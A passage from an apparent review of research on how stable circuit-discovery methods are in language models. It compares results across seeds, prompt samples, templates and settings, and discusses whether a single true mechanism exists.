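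But the low overlap under the task loss may also mean that the loss constrains the circuit too little. A circuit can get the name right while producing a very different distribution from the network's, perhaps by a method the network doesn't use, as the three-edge circuit may do. A researcher who wants to know which edges *can* do a task has good reason to use the task loss. The KL loss seems better for finding out how the network produces its own output, although circuits found with it from different starts still differ considerably, with an overlap of only 0.34.

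### A study with nearly identical circuits

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, found much higher agreement. They looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in GPT-2 small and three newer models of three to four billion parameters. For example, the prompt "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for a thing or an event. With three seeds, the circuits for each model overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 and were equally faithful at the same size.

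The method Punzo and colleagues used explains much of the difference. EAP-IG learns no mask, so it has no random start. Their seeds determined which 500 pairs of prompts were used to score the edges. The result shows that the EAP-IG ranking is stable when the sample of prompts changes, but it does not show whether a mask search would end in the same place from different starts.

EAP-IG also handles redundant edges differently from mask learning. Mask learning penalizes every open edge, so in the two-edge example it drops one of them, and which one it drops can depend on the seed. EAP-IG gives both edges the same score, so a researcher who keeps the highest-scoring edges will normally keep both. EAP-IG circuits can therefore match closely even when a network contains many interchangeable edges.

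The circuits were larger too. Punzo and colleagues counted the query, key and value edges between each pair of components as one merged edge. By this count, three of the four models needed 7 to 13 per cent of all edges to reach 85 per cent faithfulness. The GPT-2 circuit had 1,342 merged edges, about 12 per cent of the total, whereas DiscoGP's IOI circuits had 3 per cent of unmerged edges. Chance overlap at the GPT-2 circuit's size is about 0.06, so size alone cannot account for overlaps of 0.8 or more. But a larger circuit has more room for redundant edges, which a search under strong pressure to be sparse has to choose between.

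The prompts were also very uniform. Every one followed the template "The [noun] was [verb] by the", and the researchers scored edges only on pairs that the model got right by a clear margin. When they replaced the possible answers with names of people, places and organizations and reran EAP-IG, the overlap between GPT-2's old and new circuits was only 0.42, partly because the new circuit was smaller. Chen and colleagues likewise found that plain EAP gave different IOI circuits when they changed only the names. Averaging over many random variations may help. *Certified Circuits* (2026) takes this approach and reports overlaps above 0.95 across 40 seeds for image classifiers.

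Punzo and colleagues also looked for backup circuits. They removed a model's circuit, ran EAP-IG on what remained, and found no circuit with a faithfulness above 0.0005. Removing just the 20 highest-scoring merged edges was almost as damaging, with a highest faithfulness of 0.056. No other set of 20 edges they tested did comparable damage.

This may be compatible with the many alternatives that Chen and colleagues found, because Punzo and colleagues prohibited every edge of the first circuit, while the repulsion penalty only discouraged reuse. A second search under the penalty could therefore keep the few edges it needed. Both results would follow if a network had a small set of edges that nearly every route passes through and many interchangeable edges elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since removing circuit A also ruined performance on the task,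 although most of circuit B remained.

The two studies differ in task, method, sparsity and type of ablation, so we cannot tell from their overlaps alone which difference matters most. To separate the effect of the task from that of the method, one could run DiscoGP with several seeds on the animacy prompts in GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG with several prompt samples on IOI.

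## Do methods with no random start give stable circuits?

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG use no random numbers, so two runs on the same inputs return the same circuit. This repeatability is weak evidence about the network, since a program that always returned the first 400 edges in the list would be just as repeatable. Each method still has a starting point, such as the order in which it tests edges or the set of prompts it uses, and a researcher has to change it to find out how much it matters.

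The results also matter for warm starts, because prompts or settings that ranked the edges differently would also give the later search a different prior.

### ACDC with the heads in a different order

ACDC works backwards from the output, so the structure of the network fixes the order of the layers. It does not fix the order of the attention heads within a layer, because they run in parallel and none receives another's output. The original program simply visits them by number. Chen and colleagues changed the order of the heads within each layer on IOI and left everything else alone, including the threshold of 0.00398:

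| Ablation | Average edges in a circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

With interchange ablation, about half of an average circuit appears whatever the order, and the other half depends on the arbitrary numbering of the heads. Any two of these circuits share at least 174 edges out of at most 608, an overlap of at least 0.29, while random circuits of this size would share about four edges. With zero ablation, only 14 per cent of an average circuit appears whatever the order.

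Redundant edges are one likely reason that the visiting order affects the circuit, since ACDC keeps whichever of them it visits last. Order can matter even without redundancy. Near its minimum, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the disturbance, so early removals add less divergence than later ones. Suppose ten edges each shift the output by the same small amount in the same direction, and removing $n$ of them produces a divergence of $0.0005\,n^2$. The first removal adds 0.0005 and the fourth adds 0.0035, but the fifth would add 0.0045, which is over the threshold. ACDC therefore removes the first four edges it visits and keeps the other six, although all ten matter equally.

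### EAP with different names in the prompts

EAP does not visit edges in a sequence, and its only setting is $k$, the number of edges to keep. Chen and colleagues varied only the names in the IOI prompts, for example by replacing John and Mary with Alice and Bob. The circuits changed, and their average overlap fell as $k$ rose.

Random circuits would show the opposite pattern, overlapping more as they grow. A likely explanation is that a few edges score far above the rest, while many lower-ranked edges have nearly equal scores, so a slight change in the prompts reorders them. If so, raising $k$ to make an EAP circuit more accurate also adds more and more edges whose inclusion depends on which names the prompts use.

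Chen and colleagues argue that a method that found *the* mechanism would be unaffected by names, because names are irrelevant to the task. But the network has to output one of the names, and the edges that help it produce "Mary" may differ a little from those that help it produce "Alice". Averaging over many names should remove much of this effect, though how many prompts that takes is a statistical question.

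### A circuit as a statistical estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat it as one. Let $S(e, x, x')$ be the change in the output when edge $e$ carries its value from the corrupted prompt $x'$ while the network reads the prompt $x$. What a researcher wants to know is the average of this effect over every prompt that belongs to the task,

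$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[S(e, x, x')\big].$$

The researcher has only a finite set of prompts, so they use the average over that set to estimate $\mu_e$. A selection rule then uses these averages to decide whether each edge is in the circuit. A small error in an average can make a large difference, because it can move an edge across the cut-off and so into or out of the circuit.

EAP's rough approximation explains only part of the instability, because an edge's actual effect also varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by ablating each edge exactly, on each prompt separately, for IOI and for the task of completing a range of years. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean, so EAP adds noise to the real variation.

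An average can be reliable even when scores vary between prompts, because its error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Suppose two edges have true averages of 1.0 and 0.9, and their scores are independent and normally distributed. If each edge's standard deviation equals its mean, averaging over 100 prompts puts the two in the wrong order about 23 per cent of the time. Halving the standard deviation, as exact ablation roughly does, cuts this to 7 per cent. Keeping the noisier estimates but using 1,000 prompts cuts it to 1 per cent. Edges with closer averages need far more prompts, and a ranking of 32,491 edges is likely to have many close pairs near the cut-off.

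Méloux and colleagues then reran the whole EAP-IG procedure on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. In one test they drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts, with replacement, a technique known as the bootstrap. In others they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. The tasks were IOI, year completion, and subject–verb agreement, where the network must choose a singular or plural verb. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's:

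| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Sample drawn from the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

They take the first row as a sign that individual edges vary with the sample, and the other two as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to new wording. But the first row is odd, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The averages have the same standard error in both cases. On IOI with the basic Llama model, the circuits also disagreed with the network on 66 per cent of prompts in the bootstrap test, compared with 15 per cent in the new-dataset test. Something besides the sampling must have differed between the tests, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is poor evidence that rewording matters less than resampling.

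The averages also include an overlap of 1.00 for GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement, where the circuit had a single edge. Without this case, the bootstrap average is 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable, and only the one-edge circuit reached it in the bootstrap test.

### Changing the settings of EAP-IG

For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and compared seven configurations. These differed in the attribution formula, how scores were combined across prompts, and what replaced an ablated edge's value. They measured each circuit's overlap with a median circuit for the task. The lowest overlap was 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on year completion. They conclude that the variants isolate different artefacts of noisy scores.

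These figures come from very small circuits. The 0.071 is the overlap between circuits of six and nine edges that share one edge. The 0.086 is the overlap between circuits of 28 and ten edges that share three, and it would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the whole of the smaller one. The settings clearly changed the output, but all seven IOI circuits were poor, disagreeing with the full network on at least 69 per cent of prompts. On subject–verb agreement, the overlaps were all above 0.5, although those circuits were no more accurate.

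In a larger experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings together on year completion and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. About half of those 464 appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 70 per cent. The repeated DiscoGP searches similarly drew on a limited pool of edges.

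The corrupted prompt is also a setting, and in another test the researchers varied it by adding random noise of different strengths to the encoded text. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a noise level of about 0.2. Weak and strong noise test different things about the network, so part of this change may correctly reflect the difference in what is being tested.

### Why conductance ranks edges better

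Some of EAP-IG's instability may come from its formula. As the input moves in equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the original, the value on an edge rarely moves in equal steps. It may hardly change at first and then jump. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight regardless. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace it with conductance, an older measure that weights each gradient by how far the edge's value moves during that step. If the value passes through $a^0, a^1, \dots, a^K$ and $M$ is the output measure, the conductance is

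$$I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big).$$

EAP-IG in effect replaces the last factor with its average, $(a^K-a^0)/K$.

Suppose the input moves from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Edge 1 carries $t^2$ and adds the square of that value to the output. Edge 2 carries $t$ and adds 0.8 times that value. Ablating edge 1 lowers the output by 1 and ablating edge 2 lowers it by 0.8, so edge 1 matters more. With many small steps, conductance gives these same two numbers. The EAP-IG formula gives 0.8 for edge 2 but only $\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = 0.67$ for edge 1, so it wrongly ranks edge 2 above edge 1. For most of the path, edge 1's gradient is small and its value barely changes, but EAP-IG weights that stretch as heavily as the rest.

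Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly in this sense when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that integrated gradients can fail to. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers mix its terms, so the theorem does not cover edges that interact. Like EAP-IG, conductance gives the two interchangeable edges in the earlier example equal scores, so the scores provide no basis for choosing between them.

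A ranking can be correct without being stable, because an edge's effect can vary from prompt to prompt, and a score that tracks the effect perfectly will vary with it. The evidence for stability is experimental. For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They used two sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. Circuits from their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more, with similar faithfulness. Both methods took 200 steps along the path, so CEAP's greater overlap did not come from using more steps.

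### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues ran that comparison within one sentence template at a time because circuits can depend on the template. In another experiment, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, choosing a size at which the circuits were reasonably faithful on average. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits for IOI and year completion also depended on the template, as did those in Pythia-160M.

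Part of the gap may come from where the templates put the noun that the verb must agree with. In "The books that the author", the corrupted prompt changes the last noun, which is at the position where the network predicts the verb. In "The author from the cities", it changes the first noun, and attention heads have to carry the singular forward past "cities". The edges that respond to the change would then differ even if the network chose the verb in the same way afterwards. This explanation doesn't establish whether the circuits compute the same thing.

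The mix of templates in a dataset can change the circuit, which is a separate problem from sampling noise. Suppose that one set of edges has an effect of 1 on template A and none on template B, and another set has the reverse. In a dataset with 70 per cent A, the average effects are 0.7 and 0.3, so a small circuit will consist of the first set. With 70 per cent B, it will consist of the second. Adding prompts in the same proportions makes each result more repeatable but does not remove the dependence on the mix. Scores used as a warm start carry this dependence into the mask.

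Méloux and colleagues found high overlap under paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, for which Wu and colleagues report near-zero overlap, so the two results do not conflict. Punzo and colleagues found nearly identical animacy circuits, but these all came from one template.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there are endless templates, and that interventions on a circuit may have the wrong effect on untested sentences. They once used a circuit found on one prompt to push the network towards plural verbs on another, but this favoured singular verbs instead. However, the 30 templates in their subject–verb data (15 patterns, each in a singular and a plural version) formed two clear groups. If new templates mostly join existing groups, a handful of circuits might cover the task. The experiment does not show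 how often new templates do so.

They also tested the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained, to see whether having fewer connections forced a model to reuse one circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates did overlap more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks, and to a similar extent on one of the two tasks. This suggests that the overlap may have increased only because the models had fewer parts to choose from.

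### Thousands of defensible settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about the same model. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a circuit is of little use as documentation if a second analyst using other reasonable settings would report a contradictory one. Mahale used EAP and related methods to find circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices at once. All the options came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance.

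Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 yielded a circuit that passed the chosen threshold. A fixed rule then described each circuit by where it was concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen circuits had different descriptions 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common description, a distributed circuit in the early layers, applied to 41 per cent of the circuits, and the next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, applied to 28 per cent.

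The median overlap between two circuits was 4 per cent, partly because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. In about 47 per cent of all pairs, one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so their overlap could not have exceeded 4 per cent even if the larger had contained the whole of the smaller. Among circuits of equal size, the rate of disagreement between statements also falls, from 73 to 27 per cent.

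Mahale also worked out how often statements would still differ if all analysts agreed on one choice and varied the rest:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining disagreement | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Type of ablation | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Discovery objective | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt wording | 0.723 | 0.008 |
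| Seed | 0.731 | 0.0009 |

Standardizing any one choice would not solve the problem. The reductions in disagreement from fixing each choice add up to only about 0.25, because the other choices still produce disagreement, so the reductions should not be read as shares of the total. The metric's effect is also hard to separate from the threshold's. One of the four metrics yielded a circuit in nearly every combination, compared with 22 to 37 per cent of combinations for the other three, and it supplied 52 per cent of the circuits in the comparison.

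Here, as in the animacy study, the seed chooses prompts and does not initialize a mask, so the 0.0009 doesn't show whether DiscoGP or edge pruning depends on its starting values. It shows how little two analysts would gain by sharing a seed while they disagreed about everything else, which is different from the rate at which they would disagree if they differed only in their seeds.

The circuits do carry information about the network. At equal size, random circuits gave different statements 42 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the circuits that the methods found. Found circuits were steadier than random ones at every size up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges the random circuits were steadier, because at those sizes they spread over the whole network and nearly always produce the same statement. Found circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges also all gave the same statement,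 which lowers the average for found circuits. At smaller sizes, found circuits gave different statements between 34 and 58 per cent of the time.

### Steering directions that outlast their edges

Unstable edges matter less if the researcher only needs something computed from them. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) uses circuits to change a model's behaviour while it runs. It takes features that sparse autoencoders have extracted at several layers and links two features if both are active on the same text and point in similar directions. It keeps the links that are more common in examples of the behaviour than in contrasting examples. At each layer, it averages the directions of the linked features, then adds or subtracts that average to steer the model.

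Saadatinia and colleagues redrew the examples twice for the model Gemma-2-2B. The two circuits for toxic language overlapped by 0.77, and the two for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) overlapped by 0.58. The steering directions had average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and the effects on behaviour were almost the same.

Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose two circuits each have eight features in a layer and share six of them, for an overlap of 0.6. If different features had a cosine similarity of zero, the two averages would have a similarity of 0.75. If every pair of different features had a similarity of 0.5, it would be 0.97, because the features the circuits don't share would still point in similar directions. The average direction is stable because it does not depend on the exact links, so its stability is not evidence that any particular link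 is right.

The directions are not always stable either. In a separate test, Saadatinia and colleagues kept the examples of the behaviour and changed only the contrasting ones. For toxicity, the similarity was 0.94 with a fresh draw of similar texts and 0.60 with general web text. For sycophancy, even a fresh draw of similar prompts lowered the similarity to 0.45 and the reduction in sycophancy from 0.070 to 0.014. With unrelated text, the method had no effect on sycophancy.

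### How much comes from data, settings and order

Sampling noise seems to be the smallest of these problems and the easiest to fix. It made almost no difference in Mahale's grid, and for circuits within one template, more prompts and a better score both reduce it. The choice of templates is a more serious problem because it can bring the overlap close to zero on subject–verb agreement, although the two wordings in Mahale's grid mattered little on IOI.

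In every study that varied both settings and prompts, settings accounted for more of the disagreement. In Mahale's grid, using the same metric removed about fifteen times as much disagreement as using the same seed and the same wording combined. Much of this effect comes from differences in circuit size, so two researchers who fix the number of edges before comparing their circuits will avoid a good deal of it, though about a quarter of the statements would still conflict.

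Among these methods, visit order affects only ACDC, where it determines up to half of an average IOI circuit under interchange ablation. Mahale's grid did not include ACDC, so the effect of visit order cannot be ranked against the effects of the other settings.

A warm start fixes all the choices behind its scores before mask learning begins. If ten warm-started searches use the same EAP-IG scores and differ only in their seeds, they share the same prompts, template mix, kind of corruption and attribution formula. High overlap among the ten could come from the network or from the scores, and adding more seeds would not show which. Recomputing the scores before each search, with different prompts and settings, would at least vary the starting point.

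## Is there a single true mechanism to find?

The ranking a search starts from can be wrong only if there is a fact about which edges produce the behaviour. If there is, a search that returns the same ranking may have failed. Repeated searches that return different circuits, all of which perform the task, give some reason to doubt that a single set of edges produces the behaviour.

### Why working circuits can disagree

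If two searches on the same network return different circuits that both do the task, the network may have a single mechanism that at least one of the searches missed. A circuit can perform a task by a method that the network doesn't use, as the three-edge IOI circuit may do by responding to the repeated name. If a warm start led the search to such a circuit, a report that confirmed the prior would be wrong about the network.

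The network may instead have several mechanisms in use. A circuit that contains only one is then correct but incomplete, and if the search confirms the prior, the initial scores determined which mechanism the researcher reports. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that this happens within ordinary tasks. Circuits found on different variants of one task can share few edges and work badly on each other's prompts. A circuit found on a mixture of prompts can also be faithful because it combines several mechanisms, so high faithfulness is not evidence that there is only one. The paper's method groups prompts that the model seems to process similarly and searches for a circuit in each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses and tests them by comparing how faithful each circuit is on the other groups.

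The remaining possibility is that one mechanism has many equivalent descriptions. If two edges carry copies of the same signal and either is enough, a sparse circuit will leave one out, and it makes little difference which. If the circuit confirms the prior, that means only that the scores determined which edge was kept. This does harm when a researcher reads too much into the circuit, for example by cutting the edge it includes to stop a behaviour that the other edge will sustain.

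The loss can't always distinguish between these possibilities. In the two-edge example, the edges might carry one signal from the same source, or answers that the network computed in two different ways. In both cases, the loss would have the same formula and a search could reach the same two circuits.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the working circuits in a language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did so for networks with a handful of neurons in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which preceded their statistical study of EAP-IG. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, they call an explanation of a network identifiable if it is the only one that passes the field's tests.

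Researchers trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR). They then ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed. In one trained network, 85 circuits got every answer right.

A circuit specifies where a computation happens, but an explanation also has to describe the computation. The researchers therefore tried to read each neuron in a working circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They chose a threshold, counted activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0, and accepted a gate if it correctly predicted the neuron's values from those of its input neurons. Each working circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across the whole network.

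They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carried its intermediate results. To test a match, they copied a neuron's activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm's would under the same swap. They tried only two XOR algorithms on this network. Both matched it perfectly, and there were 159 ways of assigning their steps to neurons.

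As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match for an algorithm. The counts that began with circuits are too low, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network.

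The number of candidates grew even faster. A network of this kind with a single output has 10 connections at the smaller size and 40 at the larger, so the number of subsets of connections rises from about a thousand to about a trillion. Although there were many more working explanations at the larger size, they made up a smaller share of the candidates.

Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates. This might give some hope for language models, which have to fit many tasks into the same weights. Noise in the training inputs cut the average number of working circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

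### How different are the explanations?

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They list every interpretation of one circuit, and the list suggests that many explanations counted as incompatible differ only in description.

This circuit, from another XOR network of the same size, has 24 interpretations, which use only six different sets of thresholds. Within each set, the four interpretations assign every neuron the same value on every input and differ only in the names of the gates. For example, one neuron can be read as an OR gate or as a gate that copies its first input. These gates differ only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens here because the two neurons feeding this one compute NAND and NOR, and NOR is never 1 when NAND is 0.

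The thresholds differ partly because each neuron has to be counted as either on or off. One neuron in the first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. With a low threshold it counts as a NAND gate and with a higher one as a NOR gate, and either label leaves out some of the differences in its activity.

The choice of gate has some meaning, because a researcher could force the missing combination into the network by changing activations directly and see which gate predicts the result. But the 114,230 interpretations in this network clearly aren't 114,230 different mechanisms. The number of working circuits, 59, is more relevant to circuit searches, since those circuits contain different connections. Still, a circuit that computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed might not be the part that contributes most to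 the intact network's output.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If its purpose is to predict and control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but make identical predictions. The comparison holds only for explanations that make all the same predictions. Two circuits that both perform a task can still predict different effects from cutting a particular edge, and a researcher can then decide between them by experiment. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the sparsest explanation was not enough to single one out.

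### A proof that different circuits must coincide

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that large networks are bound to contain many circuits for the same task. Suppose that a researcher runs a network on $N$ prompts and records $m$ numbers for each, such as the logits of some tokens. Stacked together, these give a vector with $D = Nm$ coordinates. Each edge $e$ has its own vector $\mathbf{s}_e$, which lists how much keeping that edge changes each number. If these changes simply add up, the output of a circuit $C$ is

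$$\mathbf{Z}^C = \mathbf{Z}_0 + \sum_{e \in C} \mathbf{s}_e + \mathbf{R}_C,$$

where $\mathbf{Z}_0$ is the same for every circuit and $\mathbf{R}_C$ is a small error. Choosing a circuit now amounts to choosing which vectors to add.

Consider only circuits with $s$ edges, and suppose that no edge changes any coordinate by more than $B$. Each coordinate of the sum must then lie between $-sB$ and $sB$. Dividing this range into steps of size $\delta$ sorts the circuits into at most

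$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

bins. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must share a bin, by the pigeonhole principle. Their summed contributions then differ by no more than $\delta$ in any coordinate.

The argument also requires the network's top answer to beat every other answer by a margin of at least $\gamma$ logits. A circuit that changes each logit by less than $\gamma/2$ will then give the same answer, because the gap between any two answers shrinks by less than $\gamma$. With a margin of 3 logits, for example, changes of up to 1.4 shrink the gap by at most 2.8. Two circuits that stay this close to the network therefore have the same accuracy as the network.

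GPT-2 small has about $10^{1937}$ circuits of 1,000 edges. If a researcher records only the logit difference on 200 prompts, and distinguishes 10,000 levels of it, there are $10{,}000^{200} = 10^{800}$ possible results. That is an average of $10^{1137}$ circuits per result, so some different circuits must give the same result. The levels are fairly fine, each a fifth as wide as the largest effect that any single edge can have.

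But the two circuits that share a bin might have 999 of their 1,000 edges in common. To guarantee a low overlap, Chen and colleagues add a second condition. Pick a circuit and count all the circuits that overlap with it by more than some limit. If a bin holds more circuits than that, at least one of them must fall below the limit. This is a much harder condition to meet:

| What the researcher records | Number of bins | What the argument guarantees |
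|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, 5 prompts | $10^{20}$ | Two circuits coincide with an overlap of 5% or less |
| Logit difference, 200 prompts | $10^{800}$ | Two circuits coincide with an overlap of about 47% or less |
| Logit difference, 500 prompts | $10^{2000}$ | Nothing |
| All 50,257 logits, 200 prompts | about $10^{40{,}000{,}000}$ | Nothing |

The counting argument can't explain the two IOI circuits that overlapped by only 4.1 per cent, unless about five prompts are an adequate test. But the argument depends on what one records, which fits the experiments with different seeds, where circuits overlapped more when the loss covered the whole output. Where the table lists "Nothing", counting alone doesn't guarantee coincidences, but they may still be common because the edges of a trained network are unlikely to have unrelated effects.

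### What the proof leaves open

The additive formula should work best for circuits close to the full network, but a 1,000-edge circuit leaves out 97 per cent of the edges. The formula fails badly in the two-edge example. Near the full network, neither edge alone affects the fidelity loss, so adding their effects predicts that closing both is harmless. When edges form a chain, the formula instead overestimates the damage. Closing one edge already breaks the chain, so closing a second does no further damage, but the sum includes that damage twice.

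The published proof also uses a smaller graph than the experiments do. Its graph has one edge for each attention head or MLP that adds to the residual stream, or 156 in GPT-2 small. This graph contains fewer than $10^{46}$ circuits of any given size, so with 10,000 levels the guarantee holds for at most 11 prompts. The same counting argument would apply to all 32,491 edges in the experiments' graph if their effects were additive, but that is a stronger assumption.

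A more basic gap is that two circuits in the same bin are similar to each other but need not resemble the network. Two circuits made of useless edges could easily share a bin. Chen and colleagues separately assume that a circuit's output stays close to the network's. As written, this assumption covers every circuit, so even a circuit with no edges would have to perform the task as well as the network.

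Part of the argument holds without bins or additive effects. The reasoning about overlap works for any large enough collection of circuits, so it can be applied directly to the faithful ones. If more than about one in $10^{22}$ of all 1,000-edge circuits were faithful, two of them would have to overlap by 5 per cent or less. Faithful circuits may well be that common, but only experiments can show whether they are. The proof makes it plausible that a network has many circuits for a task, but doesn't establish that it must.

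### Different edges, same work

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used ACDC to find circuits for the copying task from prompts with rarer or more common words, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The average overlap between circuits for different word frequencies ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 across the models. A researcher might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

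To check this, Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in the circuits for all conditions and added the edges that appeared for only one. If the added edges were specialized, they should have helped mainly with the words for which ACDC had selected them. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on those words and by 73.3 points on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, which the researchers call transfer efficiency, was 97 per cent. It was between 81 and 97 per cent in all five models, while adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

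The edges found in all five conditions recovered 14 to 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy, and this percentage was lower in larger models. The edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of that accuracy in every model except the smallest. This suggests that the circuits share most of a mechanism, although few of its edges appear in every condition.

Makou and colleagues also copied residual stream activations from one prompt into another. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the word corresponding to the copied activations at least 94 per cent of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two prompts used equally common words. In the same test on subject–verb agreement, transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 per cent.

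A test that always gives high transfer would be uninformative, so the researchers tried it where two mechanisms were known to exist. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Transfer efficiency between the rules in these models was about zero, and the circuits overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule.

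The copying circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words answered 92 per cent of the common-word prompts correctly, but circuits found on common words answered only 72 per cent of the rarer-word prompts correctly. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges. On subject–verb agreement, where the circuits for rarer words did not have more edges, the circuits found on common words transferred better in four of the five models.

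These results are good evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but weaker evidence for the single mechanism in the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. If a model copied every word by two routes at once, circuits containing different mixtures of the two would also transfer from one word frequency to another. Makou and colleagues accept that redundancy in the model would explain some of their findings as well as many descriptions of one mechanism would, and that only targeted ablation of several circuits would distinguish these explanations. However, removing any one circuit left accuracy below half a per cent, so no complete second route lay outside that circuit.

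### Different errors

Mahale reached a conclusion that seems to contradict theirs. In the study of thousands of analysis settings, Mahale also compared which IOI prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3 per cent of prompts, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Much of this agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

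Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015, which implies an expected agreement of about 59.7 per cent. Mahale argues that if the searches were sampling equivalent versions of one mechanism, their circuits would behave alike, but these circuits do not.

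The same correction weakens one of Makou and colleagues' findings. They report that, in all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts. Their circuits for these models were 88 to 96 per cent accurate on average, and circuits with those accuracies would agree on 79 to 92 per cent of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Their case for equivalence therefore depends on the transfer tests and the copied activations.

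But a low kappa does not show that two circuits use different mechanisms. Suppose they share the same essential edges, each lacks a few minor ones, and each fails independently on 5 per cent of prompts. They would agree on 90.5 per cent of prompts, but kappa would be zero. Conversely, two entirely different mechanisms might both get everything right, and kappa could not distinguish them because there would be no errors to compare.

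Many of Mahale's circuits also perform little better than chance. Their average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on circuit size, and guessing would get 50. When a circuit is nearly guessing, its successes are mostly noise, and there is no reason for the noise in two circuits to match. Kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, so mixing large and small circuits doesn't fully explain the low figure. But the equal-sized circuits still came from different methods and kinds of ablation, and changing the values that replace missing edges could by itself change which prompts a circuit fails on.

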